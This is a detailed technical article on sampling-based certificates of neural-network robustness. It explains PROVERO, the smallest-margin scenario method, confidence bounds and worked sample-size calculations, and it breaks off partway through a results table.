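# Certifying neural network robustness by random sampling: the constant-model methods and the case against them

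## What does it mean to certify a network's robustness by sampling?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a score for each possible class, and chooses the class with the highest score. Very small changes to the input, sometimes too small for a person to see, can change which class it chooses. Robustness certification tries to guarantee that this won't happen near a given input. One family of methods runs the network on many slightly and randomly altered copies of the input, then uses probability theory to turn the results into a guarantee that also covers copies that weren't tested.

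The guarantee is weaker than the word "certify" suggests, and seeing why takes a few definitions.

### Scores, margins and the perturbation ball

As an example, suppose a classifier sorts two-pixel images into "light" and "dark". The pixels have brightnesses x₁ and x₂, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The score for "light" is x₁ + x₂, and the score for "dark" is 2 − x₁ − x₂. An image with both pixels at 0.6 scores 1.2 for "light" and 0.8 for "dark", so the classifier labels it "light", which we assume is correct.

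The margin g(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For this image it is 0.4, and for any two-pixel image whose correct label is "light" it is 2(x₁ + x₂) − 2. A positive margin means the network classifies the image correctly. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, also subtract the rival score from the correct one, but take one rival class at a time. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, subtract in the opposite order, so a correct answer gives a negative value in their formulas.

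The perturbation ball of radius r, written B(x̂, r), contains every input within distance r of the original input x̂. Distance here is usually measured by the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single coordinate, so each pixel can change by up to r independently of the others. For two pixels, the ball is a square with sides of length 2r. For an image from MNIST, the standard collection of small handwritten digits, it is a cube in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel.

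An adversarial example is an input inside the ball that the network misclassifies. In the two-pixel case, the margin falls fastest when both pixels darken together. At the corner of the square where each pixel is darker by r, the margin is 0.4 − 4r, which reaches zero at r = 0.1. Every larger ball contains adversarial examples and no smaller ball does, so 0.1 is the true worst-case radius of this image.

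### Two definitions of robustness

A network is worst-case robust on the ball if

g(x) > 0 for every x in B(x̂, r).

It is probabilistically robust on the ball, with error rate ε, if

P(g(x) > 0) ≥ 1 − ε,

where x is a random draw from a stated distribution on the ball. The first definition rules adversarial examples out. The second puts a ceiling on how common they are.

At r = 0.11, the two-pixel classifier now gets a small triangle in one corner of the square wrong. The triangle takes up about 0.4% of the area, so with uniform random draws and ε = 0.01 the network is probabilistically robust on this ball. It isn't worst-case robust, because darkening both pixels by 0.11 makes it misclassify the image.

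Worst-case robustness implies probabilistic robustness for every ε and every distribution on the ball. The converse fails even at ε = 0, because adversarial examples can occupy a set with no volume. For example, at exactly r = 0.1, the only bad input is the corner point, where the scores tie. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this gap in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, where they treat a violation probability of zero as the counterpart of classical verification.

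The claim also includes the distribution the inputs are drawn from. Suppose the two pixels darken because a lamp dims, so both lose the same amount, anywhere from 0 to 0.11. The inputs still lie in the same ball, but the network now gets about 9% of them wrong. Most published experiments draw uniformly from the ball, though Anderson and Sojoudi prove their result for any distribution.

The probabilistic definition measures something different from the worst-case one, rather than roughly estimating it, and the two can rank classifiers differently. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two classifiers. The first classifier's nearest adversarial example is farther away than the second's, but the first misclassifies most of the ball, while the second classifies most of it correctly.

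Which measure matters depends on where the perturbations come from. Webb and colleagues argue for the probabilistic measure using the example of a network that recognises objects in a self-driving car's path. Nobody is likely to train such a network to be perfectly robust, or to prove it if they did, but a manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. They concede that against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, makes the same distinction, assigning worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to reliability in benign conditions. This seems right, although a system that usually faces random noise may sometimes face an attacker.

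### The two numbers in every certificate

Nobody can compute the misclassified share of a real network's ball exactly, so a sampling method estimates it, and its certificate carries two numbers.

The error rate ε is the largest share of the ball that the network can misclassify under the certificate. With ε = 0.01, at most 1% of random perturbations in the ball cause a misclassification.

The second number, δ, accounts for luck in the sampling. At r = 0.12 the two-pixel classifier misclassifies about 1.4% of the square, so a certificate with ε = 0.01 would be false. A tester who draws 100 random points still has roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing no mistakes. With 1,000 points the chance drops below one in a million. A method with δ = 0.001 has to draw enough samples that, if a ball's error rate is too high for the certificate, the method wrongly certifies it in at most one run out of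 a thousand. The confidence is 1 − δ, here 99.9%.

Li and colleagues, who used these values (ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001) in their main comparison, call the combination "probably approximately correct" (PAC) robustness. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The notation differs between the original papers. Li and colleagues write η for δ, while Webb and colleagues and Baluta and colleagues use ε for the radius of the ball.

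### Three ways to study a ball

Sampling competes with two older approaches, and both of them aim at the true worst-case radius.

Formal verification gives a lower bound on robustness. ERAN, the verifier against which both PROVERO (the sampling tool of Baluta and colleagues) and DeepPAC (that of Li and colleagues) were compared, works by abstract interpretation. It starts with a simple geometric shape that contains the whole ball, rather than a single image, and carries the shape through the network layer by layer, enlarging it wherever necessary to include every possible output. If every point of the final shape has a positive margin, the ball contains no adversarial examples. If some points don't, the result is inconclusive, because the enlargement may have added those points.

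Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how the slack arises, using plain intervals, the crudest such shape. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from −1 to 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, and the second adds those two results. The x₂ terms cancel, so the output is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. But interval arithmetic tracks only the ranges of the sum and the difference, each −2 to 2, and not their dependence on the same inputs, so it gives an output range of −4 to 4. ERAN's shapes are better than this, but the error is of the same kind and always on the safe side, so a radius that ERAN verifies is a lower bound on the true one.

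Adversarial attacks give an upper bound on the true worst-case radius. If an attack succeeds at radius r, the true radius is no larger than r, but a failed attack proves nothing because a better one might succeed. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a point in the ball. At each step, it uses the network's internals to compute which small change to the pixels would hurt the correct answer most, makes that change, and moves any pixel that has left the ball back to the edge. Li and colleagues ran it for 40 steps. On the two-pixel image, it would move directly toward the bad corner.

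Random sampling estimates the proportion of inputs a network gets wrong, which is only loosely related to the worst-case radius. Any sample the network gets wrong is an adversarial example and gives an upper bound on the radius, just as an attack does, but finding no such sample doesn't give a lower bound. Webb and colleagues tried plain random sampling on a tiny network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Counterexamples were known to exist for 172 of the properties they tested, but for 8 of those, ten billion random draws per property found none.

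Sampling is also biased toward radii that are too large. Below the worst-case radius, the network classifies every sample correctly, so a method that requires only correct classifications passes every radius in that range. Above it, the method keeps passing until the misclassified share exceeds ε. The largest radius at which such a certificate is true is therefore at least the worst-case radius. For the two-pixel image with ε = 0.01, it is about 0.116, while the worst-case radius is 0.1.

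*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three-way division, with formal verification for lower bounds, adversarial testing for upper bounds, and statistical verification for probabilistic robustness.

### Why sampling reached the large networks first

A verifier can prove that no adversarial examples exist, which is a stronger guarantee than a limit on their proportion. Around 2020, researchers settled for the weaker guarantee mostly because verifiers couldn't handle the networks people cared about.

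Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Exact robustness verification is NP-complete for these networks, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin recount. A complete verifier, one that always gives a definite answer if given enough time, splits the problem into cases according to which units are on or off, and the number of cases grows exponentially in the worst case. An incomplete verifier such as ERAN avoids this split by over-approximating, but its results can be inconclusive.

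Baluta and colleagues ran into most of these problems when they tested ERAN. They first tried it on five networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with roughly 15 to 50 million hidden units each. ERAN's developers had to extend the tool before it could read these models, and it then timed out on all of them. PROVERO finished within the limit of 2,000 seconds per image. ERAN did only slightly better on 33 smaller MNIST networks, with up to about 90,000 hidden units. One of its analyses ran out of memory. Another finished, but it was inconclusive for over half of the inputs once pixel values could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

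Li and colleagues say that verifiers can typically handle networks of hundreds to thousands of neurons. That estimate is somewhat low, given the MNIST networks just mentioned, and the same paper describes a GPU version of ERAN that could verify an 11-million-parameter network on small colour images in about 17 minutes on average. Even so, verifiers could not handle ImageNet.

Sampling avoids these difficulties because it treats the network as a black box and needs only its outputs, so it works whatever units the network contains and however they connect. On the ImageNet models, one sample took Baluta and colleagues about 0.003 seconds of GPU time. The number of samples needn't grow with the network. In Anderson and Sojoudi's method, it depends on ε and δ, not on the number or width of the layers, so a bigger network makes each run slower but doesn't require more runs. Sampling can also test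 a system whose owner won't share its internals, and Li and colleagues tried their tool on a commercial image-recognition service from Baidu.

Verifiers have improved a good deal since, which has narrowed but not closed the gap that sampling filled in 2020. The benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) include an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, with perturbations that range from a single pixel to the entire image. Other architectures lag far behind. The vision transformers in the same competition have only two or three layers, because the team that proposed them cut them down to make verification feasible, and the one tested in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) has about 76,000 parameters. Time is also still a constraint. Ladner and colleagues report a trial of the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN,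 on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per task, it timed out on 5% of 60,000 tasks, and on 14% for the hardest network.

### From 2018 to 2021

In November 2018 Webb and colleagues proposed estimating the probability of a violation instead of determining whether one exists, using a technique for simulating rare events. Their estimates had no confidence level that the user could set. Baluta and colleagues published PROVERO in February 2020, which lets the user set one and uses only a count of right and wrong answers. In October 2020 Anderson and Sojoudi based a certificate on the smallest margin among the samples. Li and colleagues introduced DeepPAC in January 2021, arguing that the previous two methods both rest on a constant model of the network and that a richer model would give more accurate results.

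A constant model is a single value that represents the network's behaviour over the whole ball. For PROVERO the value is "always correct", and for Anderson and Sojoudi it is one fixed margin.

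## How does a certificate work that only counts right and wrong answers?

A tester can check the constant model "always correct" by drawing random inputs and looking for exceptions. The tester records a 1 for each input the network gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right. This discards the network's scores, so an input it barely gets right is recorded the same way as one it gets right by a wide margin.

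### No errors allowed

The simplest certificate allows no exceptions: draw N inputs independently, and certify the ball if the network classifies all of them correctly.

If the true error rate is p, the network gets all N right with probability (1 − p)^N. A certificate is false only when p is greater than ε, and in that case the chance of a clean run is at most (1 − ε)^N. To keep the risk of a false certificate down to δ, the tester needs

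(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which means N ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the division is 6.908 / 0.01005 = 687.3, so 688 samples are enough.

For small ε, N is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore takes ten times as many samples, while cutting δ tenfold takes about 230 more in this example. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the formula, so a two-pixel image and a photograph both need 688 samples.

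This test fails many balls whose error rate is below ε. At r = 0.11 the two-pixel classifier gets about 0.4% of the square wrong, so a certificate with ε = 0.01 would be true. Yet all 688 samples come out right only about 6% of the time. Even a network with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the certificate allows, fails about half the time. A failed run is therefore poor evidence that the error rate is above ε.

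### Allowing some errors

A more forgiving test draws more samples and accepts a few errors. At a true error rate p, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors in N samples is the binomial sum

F(k; N, p) = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N − i), for i from 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i samples are wrong. This chance falls as p rises. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to exactly δ, and the tester certifies the ball if that value is no greater than ε. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which deals with systems that can decline to answer, gives an equivalent rule that avoids solving for the bound: certify if F(k; N, ε) ≤ δ. With k = 0 this is the zero-error test again.

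Allowing one error raises the number of samples required from 688 to 920. With 5,000 samples, the tester can allow 29 errors, and the two-pixel ball at r = 0.11 then passes about 97% of the time instead of 6%. Anyone with a rough idea of the true error rate can do this calculation before sampling, which is how *Available Guardrails* uses the rule.

Textbooks often replace the binomial sum with a normal approximation, which is dangerous here because good networks have error rates close to zero. If the sample contains no errors, the approximate interval has zero width, as if the true error rate were known to be zero. With one error in 688 samples and δ = 0.001, the approximate upper bound is about 0.6%, while the exact bound is about 1.3%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies, rejects the approximation for this reason and uses Clopper–Pearson. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get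 Global Guarantees*, also base their robustness measure on exact tests, warning that approximate methods can overestimate robustness.

A single error can make the exact bound jump. After 688 clean samples the bound is 1%, and an error on the next sample raises it to about 1.3%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar jumps in a case where harmful outputs were so rare that one setting produced none and another produced four.

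All these calculations assume that the samples are independent and that the network's answer to one input doesn't depend on the other inputs. The second assumption can fail if a program processes inputs in batches and the makeup of a batch affects the outputs.

### Chernoff bounds

A Chernoff bound replaces the binomial sum with a single exponential. The result is looser but easier to turn into a formula for the number of samples. Baluta and colleagues use this pair, where p̂ is the observed share of errors and a is the size of the deviation:

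P(p̂ ≥ p + a) ≤ exp(−Na² / 3p)

P(p̂ ≤ p − a) ≤ exp(−Na² / 2p)

In a clean run, p̂ is zero, so it falls below p by p itself. Setting a = p = ε in the lower line gives N = 2 ln(1/δ)/ε. For the example that needs 688 samples, this convenient formula gives 1,382, about twice as many.

Looseness of this kind matters a lot when each observation requires heavy computation, as it did for Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019). In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, they counted networks instead of inputs. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so drawing one set of weights produces one ordinary network. For each network they drew, they ran a verifier over the whole region around an image and recorded whether any input in that region changed the output too much. They preferred this to sampling inputs because adversarial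 examples often take up a negligible part of the input space.

Estimating the share of robust networks to within w, with a chance γ of being wrong, takes ln(2/γ)/(2w²) draws by a standard Chernoff formula. With w and γ both at 0.075, that is 292 networks. Cardelli and colleagues also used a bound due to Massart, which is tighter when the share is near 0 or 1, and checked after each draw whether they could stop. For shares near 0 or 1, they needed at most 171 to 181 networks. The verifier limited them to a small network that told ones from sevens, with changes to only part of the image. On larger problems they used attacks instead, so a stronger attack might succeed against some of the networks they counted as robust.

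### What PROVERO asks

Before PROVERO, *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) counted adversarial examples by translating a network into a logical formula and using a solver to estimate how many inputs satisfied it. The estimate is within a chosen factor of the true count, however small that count is. The method worked only on networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, and the largest one tested had about 51,000 parameters.

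Sampling can't offer the same accuracy at a reasonable cost. If one input in 10²⁰ is adversarial, a tester will never draw it and can't distinguish the network from a perfect one. PROVERO therefore settles for an easier question: is the misclassification probability p at most a threshold θ, give or take a tolerance τ? It makes two promises:

- if p ≤ θ, it returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ;
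- if p > θ + τ, it returns "No" with probability at least 1 − δ.

The obvious way to keep them is to estimate p to within τ/2 and see whether the estimate is above or below θ + τ/2. Baluta and colleagues take this as their baseline. Putting a = τ/2 into the looser Chernoff line, with p at its largest possible value of 1, gives

N = 12 ln(1/δ) / τ².

For τ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that requires over 55 million samples. On an image network that takes 71 milliseconds per input, they estimate that one ball would take more than 1,083 hours of GPU time.

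Most of that effort is unnecessary. If the network misclassifies 30% of the ball and θ is 10%, a few dozen samples already make the answer fairly clear.

### How PROVERO finds the answer

The basic routine, TESTER, takes two rates, θ₁ and a larger θ₂, and tries to determine whether p is at most θ₁ or above θ₂. It draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

samples and compares the share of errors with a cut-off t between the two rates. At or below t it returns "Yes", and above t it returns "No". The cut-off is

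t = θ₁ + (θ₂ − θ₁) / (1 + √(2θ₂ / 3θ₁)),

which is the point where the two Chernoff lines give the same risk of a wrong answer. If p lies between θ₁ and θ₂, TESTER makes no promise. The squared gap in the denominator makes wide intervals cheap to test and narrow ones expensive, so PROVERO starts wide.

PROVERO tests intervals on both sides of the threshold. A proving interval has θ as its upper end. If TESTER returns "Yes" for it, p is very unlikely to be above θ, and PROVERO stops with "Yes". A refuting interval has θ + τ as its lower end. If TESTER returns "No" for it, p is very unlikely to be θ + τ or less, and PROVERO stops with "No". After any other result, the search continues.

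The search begins with the proving interval (0, θ) and the refuting interval (θ + τ, 1). Each time a pair of tests is inconclusive, PROVERO halves both intervals, keeping the ends nearest the threshold fixed. It runs a test only on an interval wider than τ. Once no such interval is left, it runs TESTER on (θ, θ + τ) and returns the result.

Every test can go wrong, so the tests have to share δ. PROVERO computes

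n = 3 + log₂(θ/τ) + log₂((1 − θ − τ)/τ),

counting a negative logarithm as zero, and gives each test a risk of δ/n. There are never more than n tests, so their risks add up to δ at most. This costs less than it might seem to, because the number of samples depends only on the logarithm of the risk. Dividing δ = 0.01 among ten tests makes each of them about 50% longer.

For the interval (0, θ), the cut-off goes to zero along with θ₁, so TESTER returns "Yes" only if the sample contains no errors. The formula for N becomes 2 ln(1/δ)/θ. PROVERO's first proving test is therefore the zero-error test with twice as many samples, because it uses the Chernoff bound.

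But Baluta and colleagues never ran that test in the settings they report. In all of them, θ is no larger than τ, so the interval (0, θ) is too narrow to qualify. Every "Yes" in their experiments came from the final test, which allows some errors.

### A run by hand

Take the two-pixel classifier at r = 0.11, with its error rate of about 0.4%, and set θ, τ and δ all to 0.01. Then n is 3 + 0 + log₂(98), or about 9.6, and each test gets a risk of about 0.00104. PROVERO skips the proving interval and runs these tests, drawing fresh samples each time:

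| Interval | Samples | Errors that give "No" | Errors expected at r = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 1 | 20 | 4 or more | 0.1 |
| 0.02 to 0.51 | 46 | 6 or more | 0.2 |
| 0.02 to 0.265 | 109 | 9 or more | 0.5 |
| 0.02 to 0.143 | 278 | 17 or more | 1.1 |
| 0.02 to 0.081 | 769 | 34 or more | 3.2 |
| 0.02 to 0.051 | 2,323 | 78 or more | 9.6 |
| 0.02 to 0.035 | 7,641 | 209 or more | 31.6 |
| 0.01 to 0.02 (final) | 9,567 | 141 or more | 39.5 |

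None of the refuting tests comes close to returning "No". In the final test, about 40 of the 9,567 samples are wrong, well under the limit of 140, so PROVERO returns "Yes". The whole run takes 20,753 samples. Baluta and colleagues report the same number for a network with a built-in layer of random noise, which they tested with the same three settings.

Testing a ball takes far fewer samples when the network makes many errors in it. If the network got half of the inputs wrong, the opening test would almost always end the run after 20 samples.

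On the good ball, the search wasted more than half of its 20,753 samples on refuting tests, which can't produce a "Yes". Running only the final test, with the full δ of 0.01, would have met both guarantees with about 6,400 samples.

### Between θ and θ + τ

If p lies between θ and θ + τ, PROVERO can return either answer without violating its guarantees. A "Yes" therefore rules out only rates above θ + τ and doesn't establish that p is at most θ. In the notation of certificates, ε is θ + τ.

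At r = 0.12, the two-pixel classifier misclassifies about 1.4% of the square. With the settings of the run above, the final test averages about 133 errors, and PROVERO returns "Yes" roughly three times out of four, even though 1.4% is above the θ of 1%.

The difference is larger in one of the main experiments, which used θ = 0.0001 and τ = 0.001. A "Yes" there rules out only rates above 0.0011, eleven times the stated threshold. The final test draws nearly 30,000 samples and accepts up to ten errors.

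Baluta and colleagues don't always keep to this reading. They report at least 99% confidence that the network with the noise layer has an adversarial share below 0.01 at perturbations five times larger than its own certificate covers. But with θ and τ both at 0.01, their result supports only a limit of 0.02.

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the free zone. The tool was built to check whether a compiled network still gives the same answers as the original, but it can also test robustness. "Yes" means that p is at most θ, "No" means that p is above θ + τ, and anything in between should be reported as undecided. The tool runs a single test, updating an upper and a lower confidence bound on p as it samples. These bounds hold over all the checks together. Stopping as soon as an ordinary interval looked good enough would break the guarantee, because each extra check is another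 chance of error. In searches for robust radii at matching settings, PROVERO gave a weaker guarantee and needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples.

A tolerance also makes the result harder to explain. Mu and Lim complain that probabilistic robustness needs one parameter for the acceptable error rate and another for the confidence, and that somebody has to justify each. PROVERO's tolerance is a third parameter to justify. Reporting θ + τ as the error rate would at least prevent the most likely misreading.

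### How many samples it saved

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on all 38 of their networks. On the MNIST networks, it finished every query within the 600-second limit, taking about 30 seconds on average. More than 95% of the queries ended in "Yes" or "No", and on ImageNet more than 98% did. The rest were undecided. The published pseudocode can't return an undecided result because its cut-offs for "Yes" and "No" are the same, so the tool presumably differs slightly from it.

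PROVERO was about as conclusive on the MNIST balls that ERAN could not verify. For every ball that ERAN proved free of adversarial examples, PROVERO correctly returned "Yes".

Against the estimation baseline, the savings were large:

| Networks | θ | τ | Fewer samples than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 27 times |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 687 times |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 0.001 | 74 times |

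The baseline is a weak comparison, however, because it assumes the worst possible error rate. Even for plain estimation, it needs 55 million samples, while the Chernoff formula that Cardelli and colleagues used would need about 10.6 million.

The savings come from TESTER's formula, which needs fewer samples when θ is small, and not from the interval search. In the 687-fold case, the median query took 83,121 samples, the total for a run that goes through all ten refuting tests and then the final one. At least half of the queries therefore gained nothing from the search. TESTER alone, run once on (θ, θ + τ), would have needed about 19,000 samples. An exact binomial test needs even fewer, giving both of PROVERO's guarantees with about 10,550 samples and a limit of four errors.

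The ImageNet figure probably understates the saving. It was calculated from averages of around 740,000 samples, but the published algorithm can't use more than about 180,000 on one query with these settings. The averages seem to be totals for each image over the four radii and two pairs of settings that Baluta and colleagues tried.

### Adversarial hardness

PROVERO tests one ball at a time, but a user often wants a radius. Baluta and colleagues define the adversarial hardness of an image as the largest radius at which PROVERO returns "Yes", with θ and τ set to 0.001 and δ to 0.01. Finding that radius requires repeating the test at many radii, which complicates the confidence level.

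Baluta and colleagues then compared hardness with the smallest radius at which a PGD attack succeeded, using 25 images per network. The average correlation was 0.858, where 1 means that the two measures rise together in a straight line. For a second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, which measures distance by the square root of the summed squared changes, the average was 0.844. These correlations are surprising, as Baluta and colleagues note, because PGD uses the network's internals to look for the worst input, while PROVERO draws inputs at random and uses only the labels.

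The agreement is weaker on large networks. For PGD, the five ImageNet networks average about 0.72, and the lowest, Inception-v3, is at 0.58. Some small MNIST networks are above 0.97.

A high correlation also doesn't show how far apart the two radii are. If hardness were always ten times the PGD distance, the correlation would still be 1. Baluta and colleagues caution that hardness is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Li and colleagues compared PROVERO with DeepPAC and found that PROVERO's radii were often unnecessarily large.

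Baluta and colleagues nevertheless suggest using hardness to compare the robustness of two networks. Each of their correlations compares different images on the same network. The correlations therefore support the claim that images that are hard to break by blind sampling also tend to be hard to break by attack on that network, but they don't directly test comparisons between networks.

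## How does a certificate work that uses the smallest margin seen?

Anderson and Sojoudi use the network's scores instead of counting its errors. They look for a margin that the network reaches almost everywhere in the ball, and this fixed margin is their constant model.

### From a probability to a minimum

The best such margin solves this problem:

maximise m, subject to P(g(x) ≥ m) ≥ 1 − ε.

Call the solution m*. If m* is at least zero, the network classifies at least a share 1 − ε of the ball correctly, so it is probabilistically robust. (Anderson and Sojoudi count a tie between two scores as correct, which makes no practical difference.)

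For the two-pixel classifier at r = 0.05, margins run from 0.2 at the darkest corner of the square to 0.6 at the brightest. With ε = 0.01, m* is about 0.228, because 1% of the square has a margin below that.

Anderson and Sojoudi describe problems of this kind as generally nonconvex, and so hard to solve. When m is the only unknown, the allowed values are everything up to m*, because raising m can only lower the probability. The difficulty in this case is simpler, in that nobody can compute that probability for a real network.

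They therefore draw N random inputs x₁, …, x_N and require the margin to reach m on each of them:

maximise m, subject to g(x₁) ≥ m, …, g(x_N) ≥ m.

This problem needs no solver, because the smallest sampled margin, m̂, satisfies every constraint and any larger number violates at least one. The method certifies the ball if m̂ ≥ 0.

With 688 samples of the two-pixel square at r = 0.05, m̂ is typically about 0.209. This is below m*, so at least 99% of the square has a margin of 0.209 or more. But it is above the true minimum of 0.2. A sampled minimum can never be lower than the true one, so m̂ gives no guarantee about the worst input.

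### The scenario theorem

Replacing a probability with random samples in this way is an established technique in control engineering, called the scenario approach. For example, Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) use it in *The scenario approach for systems and control design* to design a device that cancels noise in a system whose parameters they know only roughly. They draw 5,206 random versions of the system and choose the device settings whose worst result over those versions is best. Their theorem bounds how often these settings will do worse than that worst result on versions they did not draw.

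Let d be the number of quantities to choose. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the solution breaks the constraints of at most a share ε of all possible cases. Anderson and Sojoudi choose only m, so d = 1 and

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + 1).

The theorem assumes that the samples are independent and that the problem is convex in the unknowns, meaning that if two choices of the unknowns both satisfy a constraint, so does every choice on the straight line between them. The constraint g(x₁) ≥ m allows every m up to g(x₁), so it is convex in m however irregular the network is in the sampled input x. The method therefore places no conditions on the network's size or architecture.

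The samples must also come from the noise the network will meet in use. In a later paper, *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi point out that real noise may differ from the noise in the test. They suggest that a tester who can list a few candidate distributions repeat the procedure for each and keep the smallest result. They also note that the independence assumption rules out concentrating the samples where errors seem likely.

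The scenario approach uses the same samples to choose a solution and to certify it, so it needs no separate test set. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) extends the guarantees to properties that were not used to choose the solution.

### Why 688 samples are enough

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 1,582 samples, but this method and the zero-error test each need only 688.

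The formula is a rounded-off version of a sharper result, which comes from Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*. They show that the chance of a solution that breaks more than a share ε of the constraints is at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), for i from 0 to d − 1.

For a large class of problems this is the exact probability, so nobody can improve the bound in general. One example is the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. Three numbers define the strip: its slope, height and width. The exact bound shows, with confidence 99.999%, that the strip covers at least 99% of the distribution. The rounded formula would require 2,903 points for the same claim.

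When d = 1, only the first term remains, so the bound is (1 − ε)^N. The zero-error test uses the same expression, so the required number of samples is also 688.

With one unknown, a short argument gives the same result without optimisation theory. The claim based on m̂ is false only if m̂ is above m*, which means that all N samples have margins above m*. By the definition of m*, at most a share 1 − ε of the ball has such a margin, so the chance that all N samples do is at most (1 − ε)^N.

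Statisticians call a number like m̂ a tolerance limit, which is a value computed from a sample that at least a stated share of the population exceeds, with a stated confidence. The idea goes back to work by Samuel Wilks in the 1940s and applies to any quantity one can measure repeatedly. For instance, at least 95% of the population exceeds the smallest of 59 independent measurements, with 95% confidence.

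The extra samples lower the actual risk of a false certificate from the intended one in a thousand to about one in eight million, but they also make more good balls fail. The two-pixel ball at r = 0.11 passes about 6% of the time with 688 samples and only about 0.14% of the time with 1,582.

### The same test as counting

The smallest of N margins is non-negative exactly when all of them are, that is, when the network got every sample right. The smallest-margin certificate and the zero-error test therefore always agree on the same samples. Anderson and Sojoudi's method adds a number to the result, but it isn't a stricter test.

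An experiment in their later paper confirms this, although they don't present it that way. They compare their method with R. R. Zakrzewski's 2004 method, which certifies a network if none of the samples fails. Across four MNIST networks, five radii and three error rates, the two methods certified the same percentage of images in all 60 combinations. Given the same samples, their results could not have differed. Anderson and Sojoudi acknowledge in an appendix that taking the smallest margin "coincides with a heuristic one may first try using in practice".

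They argue, correctly, that their method is still more informative because it shows how safe the answers are. For a small MNIST network with two hidden layers of 20 units and ε = 0.001, the smallest margin averaged 14.1 at radius 0.01, 12.3 at 0.05 and 10.3 at 0.1, while a count would show only that every image passed at each of these radii. At 0.5 the average was −7.2, and only 20% of the images passed.

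The smallest margin is harder to interpret than a pass rate, though. Multiplying all of a network's final scores by ten multiplies every margin by ten without changing any of its answers, so a margin of 14 in one network and 37 in another doesn't mean that the second is safer. Averages over images can also hide failures. For a larger network, with three layers of 1,024 units, the average margin at radius 0.5 was 6.9, even though 20% of the images had failed.

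### One rival class at a time

Anderson and Sojoudi measure the margin against one rival class at a time, so each certificate covers only that rival. In their experiments, they pick the rival at random for each image. If the image is a 3 and the chosen rival is 8, a certificate means that random noise rarely makes the network score 8 above 3, but the network could still confuse the 3 with a 5.

The later paper extends the method to several rivals by dividing ε and δ by the number of rivals and testing each rival with its own samples. For the nine rivals of a digit, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this takes 18,189 samples per rival, or about 164,000 in total.

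None of this is necessary for a classifier. The margin over the highest-scoring rival class is still one number per sample, so the argument for one unknown applies, and 688 samples are enough for all nine rival classes together.

### Searching for the largest radius

Anderson and Sojoudi use bisection to get a radius from the test. They keep a range of candidate radii and test the middle one, then continue with the upper half of the range if m̂ is positive and the lower half if it is negative. Each step needs new samples, because changing the radius changes the ball. They attach the confidence 1 − δ to the final radius, although that confidence applies to a single test and the search involves many.

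The resulting radius is usually well short of the largest one at which the network misclassifies at most a share ε of the ball, although they describe it as that radius. With N samples, a test that allows no errors passes half of the time only when the true error rate is about 0.7/N, and the search tends to settle near the radius where this happens. For the two-pixel image with ε = 0.01 and 1,582 samples, it would stop at a radius of about 0.103, although a certificate would still be true at 0.116.

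### The comparison with PROVEN

The main competitor was PROVEN, which Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, built on top of a worst-case verifier. It works in two steps. The verifier first finds an affine function, A·x + c, that lies below the network's margin everywhere in the ball. PROVEN then asks how likely random noise is to push this simpler function below zero. If the noise on each pixel is independent and symmetric, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, gives

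P(g(x) ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2r²‖A‖²)),

where μ is the value of the affine function at the original image (assumed positive) and ‖A‖² is the sum of its squared weights. PROVEN draws no samples, so its guarantee has no δ and can't fail through bad luck.

Anderson and Sojoudi ran both methods on fully connected MNIST networks, with uniform noise and δ = 0.00001. They averaged the radii over ten images. These are the results for the ReLU networks at ε = 0.001, which took 25,026 samples per test:

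| Hidden layers | Worst-case lower bound | PROVEN | Smallest margin | Smallest margin ÷ PROVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
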